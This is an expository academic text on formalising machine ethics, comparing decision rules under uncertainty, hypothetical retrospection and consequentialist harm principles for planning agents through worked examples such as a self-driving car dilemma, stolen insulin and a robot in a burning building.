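Some goals can be achieved only with a branching plan. Suppose there is a fire, a resident is behind a shut door, and the care robot does not know whether the door is locked. The robot can unlock only a locked door and can lock or open only an unlocked one, so no fixed sequence of actions, including [open] and [unlock, open], is sure to open the door. The robot has to try the handle and then do [unlock, open] if the door is locked or [open] if it is not. A planner restricted to fixed sequences that the robot knows will work would return no plan, even though the robot could free the resident.

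To assess a branching plan, a program must check that every branch can be executed and ends with the goal achieved, and it must determine how good each outcome is. Each yes-or-no reading can double the number of branches, so a plan with ten readings could have 1,024 branches.

### Putting duty first

The deontological part of the design requires the agent to follow its known duty. Pagnucco and colleagues build this requirement into their consequentialist proposals so that dutiful actions take priority. The simplest way to give them priority is for the program to first discard the plans that break a known duty and then compare the outcomes of the rest.

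The priority matters only when duty and outcome conflict. Suppose the car has a duty never to turn towards people. Once it has looked left and seen the two pedestrians, going straight both fulfils the duty and causes fewer deaths. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) describes a case in which the two conflict. Its self-driving car already knows that there are three pedestrians on its current route and two on the other. Switching routes would cause fewer deaths, but if the duty never to turn towards people has priority, the car stays on its route and three people die.

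A designer might get a similar effect by subtracting a penalty from the goodness of any plan that breaks the duty. With a penalty of 10, the car would stay on its route here, because switching saves only one life, but it would change route if switching would save 11. Under the two-step procedure, the car would never switch, however many people it could save. Philosophers disagree about whether duties should give way when enough is at stake, and a designer who chooses between the two methods takes a side in that dispute.

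Requiring the agent to know its duty also affects the result. In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026), a statement φ is obligatory in a situation s if φ is true in every deontic alternative, meaning every situation in which the agent's current obligations are met. We write this as Oblg(φ, s). An agent knows of a duty when Oblg(φ) is true in all its K-alternatives. Suppose the car must keep out of the side road whenever there are people on it. This duty applies in S0 but not in S1, so before the car looks, it has the duty without knowing it.

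If the program discards only plans that break a known duty, it keeps the plan of swerving blindly but discards swerving once the car has looked. A car can therefore keep more options open by avoiding information, which we would not want. The designer could correct this by adding a duty to look before turning, or a duty to turn only into a road the car knows to be clear. The car knows that the second duty applies even before it looks, because the duty is the same in both K-alternatives. By introspection, it also knows that it does not know the road to be clear, so it knows that swerving would break the duty.

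### Bad goals and bad options

A plan's outcome is considered only if the plan reaches the specified goal, which can be a problem. Suppose the car could also steer into a wall, which would wreck the car and hurt nobody. This plan has a goodness of 0 in both K-alternatives, so no other plan has a better outcome. But this plan, the only harmless one, fails the first condition because the car would not get past the junction. The car would instead look left, go straight and kill the pedestrian.

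Limarga and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their 2024 paper on consequentialist principles, where all the plans they compare reach a goal they assume to be ethically permissible. For many goals, however, a designer cannot settle this in advance. Driving past a junction, for example, is permissible until someone steps into the road. The designer could weaken the goal to "past the junction or at rest", which would let the car choose the wall. Alternatively, the designer could stop requiring the goal and count completing the journey as a benefit in the goodness function, where saving a life would outweigh it.

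Duties do not necessarily solve the problem. Delgrande and colleagues mention work on ethical planning by Lindner and others, which distinguishes deontological principles about acts from those about goals. A duty about acts, such as never turning towards people, can rule out some ways of getting past the junction. We would need a principle about the goal to conclude that the car should give up on getting past it.

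A different problem arises when every plan that reaches the goal is bad. The third condition is comparative, so if there are finitely many such plans and the goodness function gives each a number, at least one always passes. "Acceptable" therefore means only that no better plan was available. After the car has looked left, for example, the plan that passes is the one that kills the pedestrian ahead.

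An absolute standard would avoid approving such a plan. Limarga and colleagues formalise one such principle, Hedonism, which permits a plan only if its outcome is better than the initial situation. When the side road is occupied, Hedonism permits neither swerving nor going straight. But it also does not permit swerving into an empty road, because nobody is dead at the start or the end, so the outcome is no better than the initial situation.

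Finding no permissible plan is useful for a care robot that can stop and call a nurse. The car cannot stop, and it goes straight if it does nothing. Its designer therefore has to decide what it should do when no plan is permissible, and that decision may determine who dies.

Duties can rule out all the car's options in the same way. Suppose the car has one duty not to drive into people it knows are ahead and another not to turn towards people it knows are on the side road. Once it has looked left, both plans break a duty, so the two-step procedure would discard them both. To get an answer, the designer would have to say which breach is worse, or let the program ignore the duties and compare the outcomes.

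## When the possible situations call for different actions

In the car scenario of Pagnucco and colleagues, looking at the side road first gives the car a plan that is at least as good as any other in every K-alternative. If the car's camera fails, it has no such plan, so it needs a rule for combining a plan's values across all the K-alternatives into one overall judgment.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call this step uncertainty aggregation and argue that aggregation is a normative decision rather than a neutral technical one. Their formula multiplies each value by a probability, but an agent that has only the fluent K has no probabilities. Decision theorists call its choice a decision under ignorance and often describe it as a game against nature, in which the agent picks a plan and nature, which has no stake in the result, picks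 the situation.

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Limarga and three co-authors that applies rules for such games to machine ethics. Limarga's group adapted four rules to three approaches that reason about what the agent knows. Each rule becomes an aggregation function, which takes a plan and a situation and returns a goodness value for the plan. Zhong and colleagues list the work under two consequentialist principles: act utilitarianism, which favours the best overall outcome, and the principle of least bad consequence. The group cites Laplace, Wald, Hurwicz and Savage, and the four standard rules are named after them.

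### Four rules for a game against nature

Suppose the agent has n K-alternatives, s1 to sn, and g is the goodness function. The value of plan π in si is g(do(π, si)), or gi(π) for short.

- Laplace's rule treats the K-alternatives as equally likely and picks the plan with the highest average, (1/n) Σi gi(π).
- Wald's rule picks the plan with the best worst case, that is, the highest value of mini gi(π).
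- Hurwicz's rule mixes the best and worst cases. It picks the plan with the highest value of α maxi gi(π) + (1 − α) mini gi(π), where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1.
- Savage's rule looks at regret, the difference between the best value that any available plan has in a K-alternative and the value of the plan in question. It picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the third rule to short notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz wrote for the Cowles Commission in 1951. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls α the coefficient of optimism. With α = 0 the rule is the same as Wald's, and with α = 1 it uses only the best case.

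In an invented variant of the car scenario, the rules lead to different actions. Three people are on the road ahead. The side road has nobody, one person or four people on it, and the car cannot find out which. Goodness is again minus the number of people harmed.

| Plan | Nobody on the side road | One person | Four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Swerve | 0 | −1 | −4 |

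To apply Savage's rule, we take the best value in each column (0, −1 and −3) and subtract each action's value from it. The regrets are 3, 2 and 0 for going straight, and 0, 0 and 1 for swerving.

| Rule | Go straight | Swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (average) | −3 | −5/3 | swerve |
| Wald (worst case) | −3 | −4 | go straight |
| Hurwicz (mixture) | −3 | −4 + 4α | swerve if α > 1/4 |
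| Savage (largest regret) | 3 | 1 | swerve |

Under Wald's rule, an agent gives up the chance of harming nobody to avoid possibly harming one more person. With 100 people ahead and possibly 101 on the side road, it would still go straight ahead, even if the side road were almost certainly empty. Designers can apply the same caution to duties by counting how many norms a plan would break in the worst case.

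Savage's rule suits an agent that will have to answer for its choice. TU Delft recommends it for elected decision-makers who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. After a crash, investigators would find out how many people were on the side road and how much better the car could have done. If the car swerved, they would find that it could have harmed at most one person fewer, whereas if it went straight, they might find that it could have harmed three fewer.

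Wald's rule requires the goodness function only to rank outcomes from worst to best. The other three rules use the function's values in arithmetic, so the designer has to specify how much worse one outcome is than another.

### What the rules say about looking first

Suppose the camera works after all, can count people and has no drawbacks. The car can then look, and swerve only if it sees fewer than three people. This plan harms zero, one and three people in the three K-alternatives respectively, so it is never worse than either of the other plans.

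Looking first scores −4/3 under Laplace's rule, the best of the three plans. Its largest regret is 0, so it is also best under Savage's rule, and it is best under Hurwicz's rule for any α strictly between 0 and 1. But its worst case is −3, the same as for going straight, so the two plans tie under Wald's rule and the car has no reason to look. A designer who uses Wald's rule should first discard any plan that is never better than some other plan and sometimes worse.

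A poorer camera reports only "occupied" or "clear". If it reports "occupied", the side road holds either one person or four. Swerving then harms 2.5 people on average, so under Laplace's rule the car swerves anyway, and using the camera has no benefit.

With Hurwicz's rule and α = 1/2, the car's choice can change after it takes a reading. Before the reading, the plan "swerve if clear, otherwise go straight" has a best case of 0 and a worst case of −3, for a score of −1.5. Swerving regardless scores −2, so the car adopts the first plan. But if the reading is "occupied", swerving scores −2.5 and going straight −3, so the car swerves. If it compares its options again after each reading, it will never carry out the "go straight" part of its original plan. The designer has to decide whether the car should stick to its plan or reconsider, and this affects who is harmed.

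### Milnor's axioms

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared such rules using axioms, which are conditions we might want any rule to meet. Limarga's group also evaluated their strategies with axioms, including Linearity and Symmetry, and found that one aggregation function was more volatile in a specific situation but more robust in others.

In Milnor's versions, Symmetry requires that the order in which we list the plans and situations makes no difference. Linearity requires the ranking of plans to stay the same if we multiply every value by the same positive number or add the same amount to every value. All four rules satisfy both. Three other axioms distinguish between them:

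| Axiom | Laplace | Wald | Hurwicz | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column duplication: repeating a situation does not change the ranking | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Column linearity: adding the same amount to every plan's value in one situation does not change the ranking | yes | no | no | yes |
| Row adjunction: adding a new plan does not change the ranking of the old ones | yes | yes | yes | no |

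Laplace's rule fails the first because it counts situations. Suppose only two people are ahead. Swerving harms 5/3 people on average, so the car swerves. The designer then adds a fluent for whether the group of four includes a child, which the goodness function ignores. This splits the last possibility into two K-alternatives with the same values, and the average harm from swerving rises to (0 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 9/4. The car now goes straight, although nobody has learned anything about the road. With three people ahead, the designer would have to split the last possibility into six alternatives to change the car's decision.

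This is a practical problem in the situation calculus because the number of K-alternatives depends on which fluents the designer includes. Adding detail to the theory tends to give the crowded road more weight, because four people can differ in many ways and an empty road has no people to describe. An agent with degrees of belief avoids the problem. If the car assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the three possibilities, swerving harms 3.3 people on average, and splitting the 0.8 possibility into two of 0.4 each doesn't change that figure.

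Wald's rule has a different weakness: harm that the car cannot affect can change which plan the rule selects. With three people ahead, suppose that if the side road is empty, two people elsewhere are injured whatever the car does. The worst case for going straight is now −5, and for swerving it is still −4, so the car swerves because of injuries that neither plan could prevent. This harm does not affect the choice under Laplace's or Savage's rule, because both depend only on the differences between plans in each situation.

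Under Savage's rule, adding a plan that the car does not choose can reverse its choice between the other two. Suppose that four people are either waiting at a bus stop on the right or have left it and are crossing the side road. Steering into the bus stop would harm four people in each of the first two K-alternatives and nobody in the third. Because this plan is harmless in the third, the regret there rises from 1 to 4 for swerving and from 0 to 3 for going straight. The largest regret is now 3 for going straight and 4 for each of the other plans, so the car goes straight instead of swerving.

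Milnor showed that no rule satisfies all of the axioms. Laplace's rule is the only one that gives a complete ranking of plans, prefers plans that are better in every situation, and satisfies symmetry, row adjunction and column linearity. It fails column duplication, so a designer has to give up at least one of these conditions.

Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz later showed that, given two further mild conditions, a rule that meets versions of both row adjunction and column duplication can depend only on each plan's best and worst outcomes. In the original example, such a rule would give the same result whether the middle possibility was one person on the side road or three.

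### Looking back from each outcome

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed hypothetical retrospection as another way to judge choices under uncertainty. The decision-maker imagines each major way things could turn out, looks back from there, and asks whether the choice was defensible given what they knew at the time. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues turned this into a program in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023).

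They introduce the idea with Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing, but can defend the toss because it gave them an even chance of something far better than an apple, whereas someone who took the apple has no such defence for passing up the holiday. The procedure therefore recommends the toss, but Wald's rule would take the apple.

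The program starts from a list of the possible outcomes of each action, with their probabilities. For each outcome it constructs an argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there. It then compares the arguments for different actions. The argument from outcome b1 of action a1 attacks the argument from outcome b2 of action a2 if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did b2 violate a moral principle that b1 did not?
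- Was a2 more likely than a1 to violate that principle?

For a utilitarian, the questions become whether b1 had higher utility than b2, and whether a1 had at least as high an expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) as a2. Because of the second question, a reasonable gamble is not faulted just for turning out badly. An action's acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes whose arguments no other argument attacks, and the program selects the action with the highest acceptability.

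In the example with nobody, one person or four people on the side road, suppose each possibility has a probability of 1/3. If the car swerves and hits four people, the argument for going straight cannot attack the choice to swerve, because going straight had a lower expected utility. Savage's rule, which uses hindsight, would assign that outcome a regret of 1. If the car goes straight when there are four people on the side road, its regret is 0, because it took the best action for the actual situation. But the outcome in which swerving harms nobody still attacks the argument for going straight. This program compares every outcome of one action with every outcome of another, while Savage's rule compares plans within one situation.

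When a designer uses only utilitarianism, with one scale of value, the procedure adds little. If one action has a higher expected utility than all the others, nothing can attack any of its arguments, and every other action has at least one argument that fails. The program therefore selects the same action as an expected utility calculation would, but it also produces a justification in the form of a challenge and a reply.

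The procedure is more useful when the designer includes several moral theories. Kolker and colleagues test it on an automated university library. The night before an exam, a student asks for help finding material. The library's records show that all the other students borrowed the same book, and the system can either recommend it or ignore the records. Recommending the book raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but there is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out that their data was used.

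If a pass is worth 1 and nothing else matters, the program recommends the book. It still does if discovery counts as −1, because recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.49, compared with 0.3 for ignoring it. If discovery counts as −5, the expected utility of recommending the book falls to 0.29, so the program ignores it. This choice depends on a difference of 0.01, and nobody could measure the harm of discovery that precisely.

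In another test, Kolker and colleagues assign value only to the student passing the exam, but add a rule that forbids the misuse of personal data. Recommending the book always breaks this rule, so every argument for recommending it is attacked and its acceptability is 0. Ignoring the book never breaks the rule, but it can be attacked on utilitarian grounds if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so its acceptability is 0.3. The program therefore ignores the book. The designer could not have applied any of the four rules for games against nature without first putting the data breach and the exam result on a single scale. The program avoids this by generating attacks separately under each theory.

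Unlike the four rules, the program needs probabilities, though they can be rough, such as "probable" for 75%, plus or minus 12 percentage points. In the situation calculus, the probabilities could come from the weights that Bacchus and colleagues attach to K-alternatives, but an agent with only the fluent K could not use the program's procedure.

Kolker and colleagues also let the designer divide values into classes, so that any value in a higher class outweighs every value in a lower one. The designer then doesn't have to say how many apples a holiday is worth. But as they acknowledge, the higher class takes priority however unlikely its outcomes are, so an agent might give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday.

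### Whether to steal the insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure from single actions to policies, which specify what to do in each state at each time. The test case is an established dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it.

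In the small model, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits, so he has a 0.16 chance of surviving until it arrives. If he steals the insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both he and Carla live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. Each death counts as −10, so the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. A second theory forbids stealing absolutely, and the two theories have equal rank.

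For each theory, the program now calculates the probability that an action leads to an outcome whose argument is attacked under that theory. It adds these probabilities to get the action's non-acceptability, and selects the action with the lowest total. The utilitarian theory attacks waiting in every outcome where Hal dies, which gives waiting a total of 0.84. The rule against theft attacks stealing in every outcome, which gives stealing a total of 1. The program therefore selects waiting, although stealing has the higher expected utility.

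Kolker and colleagues then ran a more detailed model, in which the delivery is 200 minutes away, time passes in ten-minute steps, and Hal may be caught on the way. The model treats Hal's welfare and Carla's as separate theories. With these two and the rule against stealing ranked equally, the program chose to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.237. Without the rule, the figure was 0.109. The rule probably adds so little because Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin, so he often dies before he can take any, and outcomes without a theft do not break the rule. The verdict on theft therefore depends partly on how finely the designer divides up time.

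The total also depends on how the designer counts theories. If the utilitarian theory appeared twice in the small model, under two names, its attacks would count twice. The non-acceptability of waiting would rise to 1.68 while that of stealing stayed at 1, and the program's output would be that Hal should steal. Laplace's rule has the same fault, because its result depends on how the designer counts situations.

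The designer can rank the theories instead of counting them equally. A higher-ranked theory that favours a policy then blocks attacks on it from lower-ranked ones. In the detailed model without the rule against theft, Hal steals the insulin if his welfare ranks above Carla's, and stays at home if hers ranks above his. In either case the chosen policy has a non-acceptability of 0, so the program reports no dilemma.

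## Testing ethical principles as rules for selecting plans

Milnor compared decision rules by checking which axioms each satisfies. Limarga and colleagues do the same for ethical principles in their 2024 paper. They object that most researchers in machine ethics formalise a principle from their own intuitions and never compare it formally with the alternatives. They therefore write five consequentialist principles in a common form and test each against fifteen properties.

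### Five principles in one form

Each principle is expressed as a selection function, EP, which takes a set of plans Π and the initial situation S0 and returns the plans in Π that the principle permits. Π contains only admissible plans, meaning executable plans that reach a goal assumed to be permissible. A planner normally has to return at least one plan, but EP can return several or none.

Two of the principles use a goodness function g, where g(π) is the goodness of the state that plan π leads to. The goodness of the initial state is g([]), where [] is the empty plan. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) gives one way to define such a function: add up the utilities of all the facts true in the final state.

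- Utilitarianism: {π ∈ Π : g(π) ≥ g(π′) for all π′ ∈ Π}. A plan is permissible if no other plan has a better outcome.
- Hedonism: {π ∈ Π : g(π) > g([])}. A plan is permissible if it leaves things better than they were at the start.

In philosophy, "hedonism" usually means the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, but here it means only this comparison with the start. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) includes a similar rule called Benefits vs. Costs, which forbids an action only if its bad consequences outweigh its good ones. It therefore permits neutral actions, which Hedonism forbids.

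The other three principles need no numbers. The designer lists the sentences that count as harmful, such as "an employee is injured". Each sentence is either harmful or not, with no degrees of harm. Let harms(π) be the set of harmful sentences that are true after π, and harms([]) the set that are true at the start. A harm is unavoidable if it is true after every plan in Π, and U(Π) is the set of unavoidable harms. The definitions then come to this:

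- No New Harm: {π ∈ Π : harms(π) − harms([]) ⊆ U(Π)}. Any harm that was absent at the start and present at the end must be unavoidable.
- Remove Harm: {π ∈ Π : harms(π) ∩ harms([]) ⊆ U(Π)}. Any harm that was present at the start and is still there at the end must be unavoidable. Someone who could save a drowning child and does nothing breaks this principle.
- Harm Avoidance: {π ∈ Π : harms(π) ⊆ U(Π)}. Any harm present at the end must be unavoidable.

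Harm Avoidance permits a plan exactly when No New Harm and Remove Harm both permit it, because every harm at the end was either present or absent at the start. Limarga and colleagues compare Harm Avoidance to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction.

The exception for unavoidable harm makes these principles more useful than a flat prohibition. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) notes that the principle Do No Harm, under which inflicting any harm is wrong, gives no clear guidance when harm is inevitable. If a building's roof will burn whatever the robot does, Do No Harm may rule out every plan, whereas Harm Avoidance excludes the roof damage and evaluates the plans by their other harms.

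### The burning building

In the office fire example, all the employees are inside at the start, and the robot can evacuate them (evac), extinguish the fire (extg) and call the fire department (call). Employees will be hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building increases until the robot puts the fire out. If the robot does at least one action and repeats none, there are 15 possible plans, five starting with each action.

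The results that Limarga and colleagues report for the harm principles depend only on the first action:

| Plans that begin with | Injury at the end? | Fire harm at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| evac | no | yes |
| extg | yes | no |
| call | yes | yes |

Nobody is injured at the start, so an injury is a new harm. The harm from the fire counts as present from the start, and the robot can remove it only by extinguishing the fire first. The designer can list either harm or both:

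| Principle | Injury only | Fire harm only | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No New Harm | evac first | all plans | evac first |
| Remove Harm | all plans | extg first | extg first |
| Harm Avoidance | evac first | extg first | none |

Harm Avoidance permits no plan in the last column because its exception for unavoidable harms applies to each harm separately. The robot could avoid the injury by evacuating first, or the fire harm by extinguishing first, so neither harm counts as unavoidable and U(Π) is empty. A permissible plan would therefore have to avoid both harms, but every plan causes at least one.

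The designer could rank safety first by applying Harm Avoidance to injury alone and then to the fire harm among the remaining plans. Only the five plans that begin with evac remain after the first step. All five end with the fire harm, so it is now unavoidable and the second step removes none of them. The robot may therefore evacuate everyone and then leave the fire burning. To prevent this, the designer would have to list "the fire is still burning" as a further harm.

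Utilitarianism handles the ranking better because goodness comes in degrees. If g counts only uninjured employees, the same five plans are permissible. Limarga and colleagues then combine people and property in one number, and the permissible plans become [evac, extg], [extg, evac] and the same two plans with a call at the end. These four plans tie, so the chosen weights make the injuries from a late evacuation exactly as bad as the extra damage from a late start on the fire. A small change to either weight would break the tie. If the designer instead compares plans by safety first and the building second, only [evac, extg] and [evac, extg, call] remain permissible.

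Hedonism permits no plan in any version because the agent can only limit the losses, as in the driving scenario. Berreby and colleagues also permit neutral plans. Doing the same here, by replacing > with ≥, would make the five plans that begin with evac permissible when g counts only uninjured employees.

The results also depend on how the designer words the harms. In the driving scenario of Pagnucco and colleagues, going straight kills one pedestrian and swerving kills two others. If each person's death is a separate harm, each is avoidable and Harm Avoidance permits neither action. If the only harm listed is "someone is dead", it is unavoidable and Harm Avoidance permits both. Under either wording, the number of people each action kills does not affect the result.

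### Fifteen properties

Limarga and colleagues take eight of their properties from the ethics literature and the other seven from the theory of choice, which studies how a person's or a group's choices should change when the options do. They draw those seven from Lindström's *A semantic approach to nonmonotonic reasoning* (2022), where a selection function picks the most plausible states from a set of possible ones. An agent that believes whatever is true in its most plausible K-alternatives selects states in this way. Limarga and colleagues instead use the function to pick permissible plans.

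The table gives each property in words, followed by the results. "Util." is Utilitarianism, "Hed." is Hedonism, and "New", "Remove" and "Avoid" are the three harm principles.

| Property | What it requires | Util. | Hed. | New | Remove | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential Equivalence | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan that ends in the same state | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Maximal Welfare | No available plan has higher goodness than a permissible one | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
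| Aggregationism | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan with equal or higher goodness | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Independence | A permissible plan is also permissible in any other set that contains it | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Beneficence | A permissible plan ends with higher goodness than at the start | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Positive Responsibility | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan that makes the same fluents newly true | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
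| Negative Responsibility | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan that keeps the same fluents true from the start | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan with the same harms or only some of them | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Consistency Preservation | If there are any plans, at least one is permissible | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Iteration | Applying the principle again to the permissible plans rejects none of them | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
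| Cut | Removing only impermissible plans makes no permissible plan impermissible | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Aizerman | Removing only impermissible plans makes no impermissible plan permissible | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Chernoff | A permissible plan is also permissible in any smaller set that contains it | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sen | If two sets share a plan that is permissible in both, every plan permissible in their overlap is permissible in both | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
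| Arrow | If a smaller set keeps at least one permissible plan, its permissible plans are exactly the ones it keeps | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The theorem accompanying the table lists only four properties for Hedonism: Consequential Equivalence, Aggregationism, Independence and Beneficence. The table has six more ticks, from Iteration to Arrow, and these are correct. Hedonism compares each plan only with the initial situation, so EP(Π, S0) is the part of Π that belongs to a fixed set of beneficial plans. All six properties follow because adding or removing other plans never changes whether a given plan is selected.

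The tick showing that No New Harm satisfies Positive Responsibility is correct only if each harm is a single fluent, a condition the definitions do not state. Suppose the robot can flood the top floor with carbon dioxide, and the designer lists "people are inside and the floor is full of gas" as a harm. The plans [gas] and [evac, gas] both make only the fluent for the floor being full of gas newly true, so Positive Responsibility requires the same verdict on both. But No New Harm forbids the first, which suffocates people, and permits the second. Giving the harm its own fluent, such as Suffocating, makes the tick correct.

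### Adding and removing options

Independence and Chernoff use the same formula:

EP(Π, S0) ∩ Π′ ⊆ EP(Π′, S0)

Independence requires that a plan permitted in a set Π also be permitted in any other set Π′ that contains it, while Chernoff requires this only when Π′ is a subset of Π. Under a principle that satisfies Chernoff but not Independence, a permitted plan can become impermissible when other options are added, but not when they are removed. Limarga and colleagues compare this to wealth, since the richest person in Timbuktu need not be the richest person in the world.

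Berreby and colleagues similarly distinguish principles that compare options from principles that judge each action alone. In their example, a doctor chooses among three experimental treatments. For every 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. Benefits vs. Costs permits both Beta and Gamma because each cures more patients than it kills. Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, but it would permit Beta if Gamma were unavailable.

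Harm Avoidance fails Independence because a new plan can make an unavoidable harm avoidable. If [call] is the robot's only plan, the injuries are unavoidable and [call] is permissible. Once [evac] is also available, the robot can prevent the injuries, so [call] becomes impermissible.

Harm Avoidance does satisfy Arrow, which we can prove in three steps:

1. Every plan in Π has all the unavoidable harms, so Harm Avoidance permits π exactly when harms(π) = U(Π).
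2. Suppose π is permissible in Π and also belongs to a smaller set Π′. Any harm shared by all the plans in Π is shared by all those in Π′, so U(Π) ⊆ U(Π′). Since π is in Π′, we also have U(Π′) ⊆ harms(π) = U(Π). The two sets of unavoidable harms are therefore equal.
3. Harm Avoidance thus applies the same test in both sets, and a plan in Π′ passes it exactly when it passed in Π.

According to Lindström, Arrow is equivalent to Chernoff and Sen together, and Chernoff implies Cut, which implies Iteration. The proof therefore establishes five of the ticks for Harm Avoidance.

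The harm principles satisfy Cut but fail its converse, Aizerman. Limarga and colleagues attribute this to the harm principles permitting every plan that reduces harm, instead of only the best ones. An argument that Lindström uses shows more exactly when Aizerman fails. Suppose a principle satisfies Arrow, and we remove only impermissible plans from Π to get Π′. If Π had a permissible plan, that plan is still in Π′, so by Arrow the permissible plans are the same in both sets and Aizerman holds. Aizerman can therefore fail only if Π has no permissible plan and Π′ has one. This cannot happen if the principle always permits something, so the harm principles could not fail Aizerman if they satisfied Consistency Preservation.

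The burning building is such a case. With both harms counted equally, Harm Avoidance permits none of the 15 plans. If smoke on the stairs prevents the robot from reaching the fire first, the five plans that begin with extg are no longer available. The fire harm is then unavoidable, so the five plans that begin with evac become permissible.

If a program cannot generate every plan, Chernoff implies that the omissions never make a remaining permissible plan impermissible. But a bad plan may look acceptable because the program missed a better alternative. Hedonism is the only one of the five principles that lets a program safely judge a plan without knowing the others.

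### What the properties establish

The properties distinguish all five principles, since no two columns of the table are the same. However, six of the fifteen rows have a tick for every principle, and only the two responsibility properties distinguish the three harm principles from one another.

Limarga and colleagues say they have no representation result, meaning a proof that only one principle has a given set of properties. They treat Consequential Equivalence, Maximal Welfare and Aggregationism as distinctive of Utilitarianism, but a principle that permits nothing also has all three, because each applies only if some plan is permissible. That principle satisfies 14 of the 15 properties in the table, all except Consistency Preservation. None of the five real principles satisfies more than 10, so principles should not be chosen by counting the properties they satisfy.

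Adding Consistency Preservation does single out Utilitarianism when Π is finite. At least one plan must then be permissible, and by Maximal Welfare it must have the highest goodness. By Aggregationism, every plan that ties with it is also permissible. No similar addition singles out Hedonism, because a principle that requires an improvement of at least ten units, instead of any improvement, satisfies the same ten properties.

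Even a complete characterisation would not show which principle is right. Consistency Preservation, for example, is attractive if a robot must always do something, but Limarga and colleagues find it less compelling in ethics because every available plan may be wrong. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) notes that consequentialist theories normally do not allow dilemmas, and by that standard the harm principles are unusual consequentialist principles. Readers will see the harm principles' cross in the Consistency Preservation row as a strength if they believe in real dilemmas and as a weakness if they do not.

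Consequential Equivalence is also open to dispute, although all five principles satisfy it. Suppose that in one plan the robot rushes up the stairs and knocks an employee over, breaking her arm. In another, the robot takes a different route, and she breaks her arm when she trips in the smoke. If all the fluents have the same values at the end of both plans, the property requires the same verdict on both.

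This is a particular problem for No New Harm, which is meant to say that an agent should not be actively responsible for harm. Its formula checks only whether a harm is absent at the start and present at the end. In the burning building example, it forbids [extg] because of injuries caused by the fire, not the robot. The designer could add a fluent such as InjuredByRobot, which would work like HasBlocked in the linen example. But the theory would then need to specify when an action causes an injury, and none of the five formulas does this.

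### When the robot does not know who is upstairs

Limarga and colleagues assume that the robot knows the initial state, and leave uncertainty to future work. Their definition can be extended using the fluent K, because EP already takes the initial situation as an argument. We can apply Harm Avoidance in each K-alternative s′ and then combine the verdicts in one of two ways:

- Cautious rule: {π ∈ Π : ∀s′ (K(s′, S0) → π ∈ EP(Π, s′))}. A plan is permissible if it is harmless in every K-alternative.
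- Lenient rule: {π ∈ Π : ∃s′ (K(s′, S0) ∧ π ∈ EP(Π, s′))}. A plan is permissible if the robot does not know it to be harmful.

"Harmless" here means that the plan leaves no avoidable harm. If the robot has only one K-alternative, the two rules agree.

Suppose the robot does not know whether anyone is on the top floor. It can flood the floor with carbon dioxide, which puts the fire out at once but injures anyone there. It can go up and lead out anyone it finds, while the fire damages the building. Or it can first look through a thermal camera, which takes too little time to matter, then evacuate the floor if it sees someone or use the gas if it does not.

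| Plan | Someone upstairs (S0) | Nobody upstairs (S1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | injury | no harm |
| Evacuate | damage | damage |
| Look first | damage | no harm |

The permissible plans depend on the rule and on which harms count:

| Harms that count | Cautious rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Injury only | evacuate, look first | gas, evacuate, look first |
| Injury and damage equally | none | gas, look first |
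| Injury first, then damage | look first | gas, look first |

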